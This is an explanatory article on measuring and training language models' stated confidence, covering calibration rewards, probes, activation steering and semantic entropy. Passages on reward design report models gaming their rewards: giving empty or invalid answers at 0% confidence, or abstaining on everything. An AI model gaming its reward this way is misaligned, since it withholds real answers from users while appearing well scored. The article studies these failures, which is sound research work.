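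For any given answer, the average score is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model scores highest on average by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 30% of questions like the one about the condolence envelope. It would average −0.33 if it stated 95% confidence and 0.09 if it stated 30%. If it could switch to answers that are correct 60% of the time and stated 60% confidence, it would average 0.36.

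The point for a right answer is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model can get the highest score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. That answer scores 0, while a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.25 on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. Its accuracy was zero, even though its ECE and Brier score were also zero, the best possible values.

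If the penalty counted double, a calibrated answer would earn $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so an answer certain to be wrong would again score higher than an uncertain attempt. A weight of 1 is the largest that avoids this.

Another common penalty, the logarithmic score, fails in the same way. With it, a calibrated answer earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for any chance between 0 and about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and guesses the next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid option at 0% confidence almost every time and never guessed right. With the squared penalty, it got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 2 points. Training with the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this failure on a set of real questions, but *On the effectiveness of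 reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that similar failures can occur on practical datasets, and derives general conditions that prevent them. A badly chosen reward would do most harm on obscure facts, where the chance of being right is low.

### Why the reward adds no facts

During training, Damani and colleagues sample 32 responses to each question and make those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose all 32 recommend the *chō-musubi*. Each gets 0 for correctness, so the rewards differ only through the calibration penalty. A response that states 20% confidence gets −0.04, and one that states 90% gets −0.81. The model therefore learns to state lower confidence, but the rewards give it no information that the *musubi-kiri* is correct.

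If one of the 32 responses recommends the *musubi-kiri* at 50% confidence, it earns 0.75, and training makes that answer more likely. The model's answer may then change, but only because the model could already produce the new one and someone had supplied an answer key. The plain 1-or-0 reward would also have reinforced that answer.

On questions outside the training set, the model has to rely on what it has learned about its own reliability. It may have learned that its answers about rare ceremonies are often wrong, and so report low confidence in its answer about the Murut gongs, but it would still not know how many times to strike them. The reward also can't correct errors in the answer key. If the key lists the *chō-musubi* knot for funerals, training makes the model more confident in that wrong answer.

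### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs. In a second experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 maths problems. They also repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. For comparison, they trained each model with the plain reward for right answers. The unfamiliar tasks in the table are five or six other tests, including trivia, science and commonsense questions.

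| Model and training questions | Reward | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks (%) | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7 | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 40 | 0.54 |
| | Right answers only | 63.0 | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 46 | 0.50 |
| | With calibration | 62.1 | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 21 | 0.68 |
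| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Before training | 56.1 | 39 | 0.56 | 47.8 | 45 | 0.53 |
| | Right answers only | 72.9 | 26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 49 | 0.52 |
| | With calibration | 72.7 | 10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 25 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Before training | 16.4 | 79 | 0.55 | 47.8 | 48 | 0.56 |
| | Right answers only | 61.7 | 38 | 0.51 | 50.8 | 48 | 0.53 |
| | With calibration | 61.3 | 9 | 0.58 | 49.3 | 20 | 0.65 |
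| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Before training | 61.1 | 34 | 0.53 | 62.8 | 28 | 0.59 |
| | Right answers only | 62.7 | 36 | 0.53 | 65.5 | 29 | 0.62 |
| | With calibration | 61.8 | 23 | 0.58 | 65.6 | 17 | 0.71 |

The accuracy gains come from training on answers. On the kind of question used in training, models with the calibration reward were 0.2 to 0.9 points less accurate than models with the plain reward. On unfamiliar tasks, they were 2.3 points more accurate in one comparison, 1.5 and 1.6 points less accurate in two others, and about the same in the fourth, an average difference of roughly zero.

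Some of the accuracy gain on HotpotQA may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reading or knowledge. The grading software accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that writes "the city of Paris" instead of "Paris" fails. OLMo-2's accuracy rose by 45 points on HotpotQA but by 3 or less on the unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that it had mainly learned the expected format.

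The calibration gains are more convincing. AUROC rose in every comparison, so the models were not just stating their average accuracy on every question. But on unfamiliar tasks, the ECE was still 17 to 25 points, and Damani and colleagues found that a model's confidences in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%. In the envelope example, the assistant might recommend one knot with 70% confidence in one response and the other knot with 60% confidence in the next.

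Caution is also easier to learn on HotpotQA because a missing paragraph is a visible sign that the answer may be wrong. The envelope question has no such sign. The trivia tests among the unfamiliar tasks are closer to the envelope question, but the averages combine them with maths and commonsense tests. An average can also hide cases where a model looks well calibrated by chance. On one commonsense test, the model with the plain reward did so only because it always stated 85–100% confidence and happened to get about 90% of the answers right.

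A developer can get much of the benefit without this training. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge the plain-reward model's answers. On HotpotQA, the classifier had an ECE of 7 points and an AUROC of 0.66, close to the results of the calibration reward. On maths, its AUROC was 0.78, against 0.67 for the calibration reward. The calibration reward did better on unfamiliar tasks, where the HotpotQA classifier's AUROC fell to 0.58.

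The written analysis of possible mistakes contributes less to calibration than the reward does. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 3 points to 9, still far below the plain-reward model's 37. Better-calibrated confidence can also improve answers indirectly. Weighting a vote among several sampled answers by their stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote, though this works only if some of the samples are right.

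### When stated confidence hardly moves

Other teams have had less success with the same reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with it on a different set of problems. ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, because the model only switched between the few confidence levels it already used most. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces. A model that nearly always writes 90% or 95% is therefore seldom rewarded for writing 30% on a hard question. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B's modest improvement on HotpotQA in the table above, but not its clear gain in AUROC on unfamiliar tasks.

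*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an even weaker result on trivia. The researchers trained the larger Qwen3-14B with a similar reward. In their longest run, its average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. ECE started at 19.4 points and at one stage dropped to 12.1, but only because accuracy had temporarily risen. The researchers had done little to tune these runs, and they claim only that calibration didn't emerge easily in their setting.

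Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of the desired output, was more successful. Training the model to state confidence derived from its own internal activations reduced its ECE on familiar questions to 3.1 points. Supervised training avoids the problem of favourite numbers because the examples contain the right number, even if the model would never have written it unprompted.

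*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also favours supervised training. It compared training methods for Qwen3-4B on the same data, covering seven tests. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 3.4 points, while reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.809. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the paper attributes this to better answers. For the trivia questions, the supervised examples were the model's own correct responses, so they could make the model more consistent but couldn't supply a fact it had never produced.

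### Training models to say "I don't know"

A model can learn to express doubt in words instead of a number, or to decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed an early method, *R-Tuning*. The model answers a set of training questions, and the researchers sort them by whether it was right. They then fine-tune it on the correct answer to every question, followed by a statement that it is sure if it had answered correctly or unsure if it had not. At test time, a system can withhold the answers that the model marks as unsure.

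Because the questions are sorted by whether the model answered them correctly, the method can catch falsehoods the model has learned as well as gaps in its knowledge, provided that the answer key is right. On a new question, though, the model must recognize a resemblance to the questions it failed. If it learns to group questions about funerals in Borneo with the failures, it will also decline the ones it could have answered.

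Ordinary fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's response to an unfamiliar question tends to imitate the fine-tuning responses to questions that were unfamiliar at the time. The model learns to produce specific guesses if those responses contain specific answers it could not have known, and learns to say "I don't know" if they do. Fine-tuning on confident answers about obscure customs may therefore teach a model to invent customs.

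Unlike a calibration reward, such a data set contains facts the model could learn. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that their model learned examples with new facts more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it made more errors about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early limited these errors. A few thousand fine-tuning examples about Murut ceremonies could therefore correct some answers but introduce errors in others.

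A model that seems to have lost knowledge after fine-tuning may instead be failing to give its answer in the required format. Damani and colleagues gave a model supervised training on 500 examples before training it on maths with the calibration reward. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the supervised training. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

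Refusal training also teaches models little about degrees of confidence. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering gives a higher average reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model does best by answering whether that chance is 51% or 99%. When they then asked the trained model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 31 points, compared with 37 for the plain reward and 3 for the calibration reward.

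A trained refusal may depend more on the prompt's wording than on what the model knows. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a confidence threshold in the prompt, and found that adding one line to the prompt stopped it from abstaining. Moon also cites work in which a model that could earn rewards for abstaining learned to abstain on everything.

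### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

Most released models go through several rounds of post-training unrelated to calibration, including supervised fine-tuning, training on human or automated preferences, and reinforcement learning.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. They counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. These confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Confident right answers also became more common, so a fairer measure is the share of confident answers that are wrong, which follows from the study's counts:

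| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, post-trained (%) | Confident answers that are wrong, base (%) | Confident answers that are wrong, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 | 41.6 | 3.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 37.9 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 45.6 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 | 47.6 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 | 43.4 | 3.7 | 23.5 |

Above the 95% threshold, the base models were wrong about as often as their probabilities implied, but the post-trained models were wrong in up to a quarter of cases.

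Part of the increase in confident errors after post-training comes from the chat format, the layout of user and assistant turns that post-trained models expect. When Huang, Li and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. They conclude that the new weights are the main cause, but the error counts support this less clearly than the ratios do. For Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 63 to 864 with bare prompts and to 1,630 with the chat format, so the new weights alone account for about half of the increase. For the other two models, they account for 34% and 15%.

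If post-training only inflated all the scores, recalibration could undo it. Moon cites an older finding in which adjusting a single temperature largely repaired a model that had looked miscalibrated after training on human feedback. On obscure facts, however, post-training also seems to make the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Huang, Li and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 after post-training. When the researchers sampled the post-trained models again, 68.4% of confident errors recurred with the same false name. Recalibrating with an increasing function of the score keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot restore the lost separation.

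Preference training may inflate confidence more than any other stage. Moon compared checkpoints from four openly documented training recipes and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 points higher after this stage than after supervised fine-tuning. A common method, direct preference optimization, shows the model pairs of responses and increases the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The standard objective keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two responses, even when the model has no knowledge to support its choice. Huang, Li and colleagues limited this gap according to the model's uncertainty. In Mistral-7B, this removed 850 confident errors, or 35.3%, which implies that more than 1,500 remained.

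Li, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, though only on maths. They trained three copies of one Qwen model on the same problems. One copy learned from a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), one from rewards for right answers (reinforcement learning), and one from the token probabilities the stronger model assigned to the copy's own attempts (distillation). Confidence here means how sharply a copy's token probabilities concentrate on a few options.

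The model's confidence before it started reasoning predicted which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.59 for the original model, 0.64 after distillation, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. Reversing the confidence ranking of the model trained with reinforcement learning would give 0.68, the highest of the four, but a developer would need graded answers to know that the ranking should be reversed.

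When confidence was measured after the reasoning, the training methods ranked differently. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and took a majority vote among only the 10% with the highest confidence. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% after reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and from 58.5% to 53.5% after distillation. A calibrator fitted before a round of post-training, or to a different point in the response, may therefore adjust confidence in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount.

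### Confidence in languages the training left out

Post-training data is mostly in widely used languages, yet it also changes confidence in others. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on instructions in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text), then tested the models on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. On the Yoruba questions, confidence rose but accuracy didn't, so the fine-tuning had in effect taught the model an assistant's style without adding knowledge it could use in Yoruba.

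Label smoothing reduced the problem. In normal training, the target for each next token is 100% on the token in the example and 0% on every other. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target moves 10% of the probability into an even spread over all tokens, so the model no longer gains by pushing its probabilities towards 100%. The table shows averages over the 42 languages for one of the instruction sets:

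| Model | Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Base | 32.6 | 5.1 |
| | Fine-tuned | 37.2 | 31.7 |
| | Fine-tuned with smoothing | 37.0 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 35.4 | 4.1 |
| | Fine-tuned | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| | Fine-tuned with smoothing | 37.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 43.1 | 2.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 43.9 | 7.1 |
| | Fine-tuned with smoothing | 43.8 | 3.2 |

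The effect varies widely between models. On a second test with up to ten options per question, fine-tuning lowered Mistral's ECE from 15.0 points to about 13 as its accuracy improved. Smoothing also had less effect on that test, leaving Llama's ECE at around 15 points.

Unlike the calibrators fitted to each language, smoothing needs no graded answers in Yoruba, so it is attractive for languages where nobody has collected any. But smoothing adjusts the level of confidence, and Gemma2-2B with smoothing still gets 63% of the questions wrong even though it is well calibrated on average.

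## Experiments on whether a model can detect its own wrong answers

Label smoothing can stop a model from being overconfident on average, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Identifying them requires a signal that differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers have looked for one by asking models about their own answers, reading their internal activations, and checking how much their answers vary between attempts.

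### Asking a model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues made an early case that models can detect their own wrong answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked models whether their own answers were true, a method now known as P(True), and found that the probability a model gave to "true" predicted fairly well which multiple-choice answers were right.

Later work found that P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, also depends on factors unrelated to the answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open models in six languages. Some of the questions covered the history, geography, culture and celebrities of the communities that speak those languages. Translating only the instruction that asked whether the answer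 was true changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 4 points, although the answers stayed the same. Average ECE was 27 to 37 points across the study's three sets of questions.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as a user's suggestion. P(True) was 16 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the models rated their confidence by choosing a phrase such as "somewhat high", the gap was 27 points.

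Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user, which lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points, depending on how they measured confidence. But they asked about all four options of every question, and three of the four are always wrong. Almost any change that lowers confidence in every option would lower ECE on this test, so the result doesn't show that their method makes wrong answers easier to pick out.

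### Steering stated confidence towards an internal estimate

A model's activations may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question and measuring the model's accuracy. They trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions.

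A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Miao and Ungar trained another probe to predict the confidence the model states, and compared the two directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

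This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model estimates its own accuracy but does not use that estimate when it states its confidence.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence on its own that the model leaves information unused, because two unrelated probes would usually have one too. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.017 for this model's 3,584 dimensions. Two probes at right angles can also give correlated predictions if activations along both directions tend to rise and fall together. Better evidence is that the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 36 points on maths problems, while the probe could predict much of the model's accuracy.

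To correct the stated confidence, Miao and Ungar use activation steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model writes. To build this steering vector, they asked for confidence under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of it. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated less than 25% from those when it stated more than 75%, and then averaged the differences over all questions. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activation and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ the rescaled steering vector, the new activation is

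$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On maths problems, moving $\alpha$ from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 23% to 99%.

For a new question, the probe estimates the chance that the model's answer is right, say 30%. The system looks up which $\alpha$ produced an average confidence of 30% on held-out questions, and steers the model with that value while it states its confidence. A separate run produces the answer, so steering can't change the answer.

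| Model | ECE before steering (points) | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, though their own figures range more widely. All the information about accuracy comes from the probe, so a developer could get much the same benefit by showing users the probe's estimate. Steering mainly makes the confidence stated in the conversation match that estimate.

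The experiments tested calibration only on maths, where a problem's wording often shows how hard it is, and the probe had learned from graded answers to similar problems. A probe could detect a wrong answer about the condolence envelope only if the model's activations differ between right and wrong answers about customs.

It may be better to ask a model for its confidence separately from its solution. When the prompt asked for both, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposing in some layers, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to the reasoning, but they report taking activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the longer instruction may be the cause.

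### Familiar and half-familiar names

A probe may partly be detecting whether the model recognizes the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a "known" component, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

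When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component in the smaller Gemma model, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" component made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The "unknown" component also reduced how much later parts of the network drew on the name, which would make it harder to retrieve any facts stored about that name.

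*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to known names suppress this default.

This arrangement could fail on half-familiar names. A name may occur often enough in the training text to suppress the refusal, even if the text rarely or never mentions the fact the user wants. The model would then answer with whatever it associates most strongly with the name. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, so they didn't test this. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a model made the kind of error one would expect, writing "Elton John" where the right answer was "Elvis Crespo". The paper attributes the error to one fragment of the prompt, which was more strongly associated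 with the wrong answer than any part of the prompt was with the right one.

The condolence envelope might be a similar case. Japan, gifts of money and decorative knots are all familiar subjects, so the question may not activate an "unknown" component, even if the model has never learned which knot is right for a funeral.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors of association look different from correct recall inside a model. The researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed the error as driven by association if this change was larger than the average for right answers. An example would be "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's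 name.

| Type of answer | Share of answers, least-known names (%) | Share of answers, best-known names (%) | AUROC of detection methods | Declined after refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 52 | – | – |
| Wrong, driven by association | 1 | 14 | 0.48–0.69 | 33 |
| Wrong, other | 94 | 34 | 0.86–0.93 | 82 |

Detection methods were good at separating ordinary wrong answers from right ones, but some methods did no better than chance on errors of association. Training the model to decline to answer had the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned, true or not.

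Some of this similarity comes from how the errors were sorted, because the method selects errors that depend on the name as strongly as right answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also disturbed other parts of the computation, such as the model's internal representation of the name, and found the same pattern.

These results are fairly encouraging for little-known people, since nearly all errors about the least-known names were of the detectable kind. They are less encouraging for customs, because a model that replaces a local custom with a globally familiar one is probably relying on an association. An invented number of gong strokes for a Murut funeral might be detectable in the activations, but the *chō-musubi* error might look the same as a correctly remembered fact.

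### Errors that repeat in every sample

Semantic entropy turns disagreement among repeated answers into a number. If a share $p_c$ of the samples has meaning $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If 15 samples name five knots three times each, the entropy is $H = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If all 15 recommend the same knot, $H = 0$, whether that knot is the *chō-musubi*, which is wrong, or the right one. Farquhar and colleagues, who presented the method as an error detector in *Nature* in 2024, claim only that it detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They exclude errors a model makes consistently because of what it learned in training.

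*Too Consistent to Detect* measures how much that exclusion matters. The researchers drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They then tested how well each method separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from all other errors. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA):

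| Method | SciQ, self-consistent errors | SciQ, other errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

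Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting ordinary errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors always have an entropy of 0, so they can tie with right answers but never have higher entropy, which limits the AUROC to 0.5. A few of the reported values are slightly higher, perhaps because the researchers drew new samples to calculate the entropy.

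The probes' performance dropped less, so the activations contain some information that the samples lack. But the probes were trained on examples of self-consistent errors, which a developer would have to find by grading answers. They also did worse when the training questions came from the other question set, and questions about customs would differ from both sets.

The definition of a self-consistent error is strict because it requires the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance of this is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%. More than half of such errors would therefore count as ordinary ones, though a user who asks once or twice would usually see no disagreement. Semantic entropy is still above zero for those errors, but one different answer out of 15 is weak evidence of an error because many right answers also have one.

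### Reasoning and repeated errors

Step-by-step reasoning usually makes models more accurate, but it may also make their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models in which a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi added four other models for comparison and collected 74,944 samples on three sets of maths problems and two multiple-choice exams.

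The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right three times. If the five wrong answers are split 2, 1, 1 and 1, then $C = 0.1$, and choosing the most common answer gives the right one. If all five wrong answers are the same, then $C = 1$, and choosing the most common answer gives the wrong one.

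In all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of problems), repeated wrong answers were more common with reasoning on. On one set of 500 maths problems, $C$ rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that produced wrong answers in both modes. The result held in all nine cases with enough data.

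Reasoning still helped overall. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, so repeated errors could outvote the right answer on fewer questions. With reasoning on, agreement among samples also remained a good signal of correctness on average, with an AUROC of about 0.92 to 0.94 on the 500 maths problems and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other sets.

Althoubi tried seven methods of weighting votes by confidence on every model and problem set, 280 combinations in all, and none was significantly better than a simple majority vote. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Damani and colleagues did improve a vote by weighting it by confidence, but they had first trained the model to state calibrated confidence.

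For the smaller Qwen model, a formula that combined six signals counted a higher probability for the final answer as evidence that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but as evidence that it was wrong when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already committed the model to an answer, so the probability measures how firmly it is committed.

These tasks were maths problems and multiple-choice exams, which didn't test cultural knowledge. Mistakes in mathematical reasoning can lead to many different numbers, but a model with one strong association may give the same wrong custom with or without reasoning. Repeated sampling on *MSQA* produced some right answers, but the study didn't measure whether the wrong ones were alike.

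Multiple-choice exams also limit how well any confidence signal can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$. Even a perfect signal can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

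One Gemma model got 38.6% right on an exam with four options per question. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, its AUROC could be at most 0.735, because it couldn't tell its lucky guesses from its wrong ones. Its actual AUROC was 0.605, which is less poor than the same score would be on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rarer.

### Whether a model has privileged access

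If a model had special access to its own knowledge, its activations should predict its errors better than another model's activations can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether they and each other would answer exam questions correctly. With the answer visible, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the answers itself.

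When the models saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for or against privileged access.

The case for using other models' graded answers to predict a model's errors is stronger. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. It separated Gemma3-27B's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a predictor trained only on Gemma's own answers. Some of the difference may be due to the amount of training data, since the combined predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each single-model predictor. Still, a developer can predict a model's errors well without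 access to its activations.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the full sets of questions, a probe on one model's activations usually predicted a second model's errors as well as a probe on the second model itself. The paper's explanation is that models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a probe can predict another model's errors by predicting its own model's errors. Three models of similar size agreed in whether they got a factual question right about 80% of the time. This explanation leaves some room for a model to have privileged access to whether its own answers are correct.

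Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, for every model and question set, but no advantage on maths. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, as expected if it came from each model's attempt to retrieve a stored fact.

This test puts outside probes at a disadvantage. If a probe has learned to rely on its own model's success, it will be wrong on every question where the two models differ. The same disadvantage applied in maths, where no gap appeared, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The gap is small in any case, and all the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full sets. They seem to detect mostly whether a question is hard for models in general.

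### When several models share the same gap

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because models often make different ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

The researchers used this by showing the first model's answer to a second model and training another probe on the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

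$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose $\lambda$ on held-out questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

The 9.6% may make errors look more independent than they usually are. The second model was five times the size of the first and probably knew many answers that the first did not. The count also leaves out errors that the second model made only some of the time. Both question sets cover science and general trivia, where a model that lacks a fact can guess many different wrong answers.

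Models' errors about customs may overlap more. If most models learn mainly from English text, and that text rarely mentions funeral envelopes, several of them may substitute the same familiar knot for the correct one. Chen and colleagues found this type of substitution across the 21 models they tested on *MSQA*, though they didn't report how often two models gave the same wrong answer.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the overlap. Suppose the second model repeats a share $r$ of the first model's right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. When the two agree, the odds that the answer is right become

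$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{r}{w}$$

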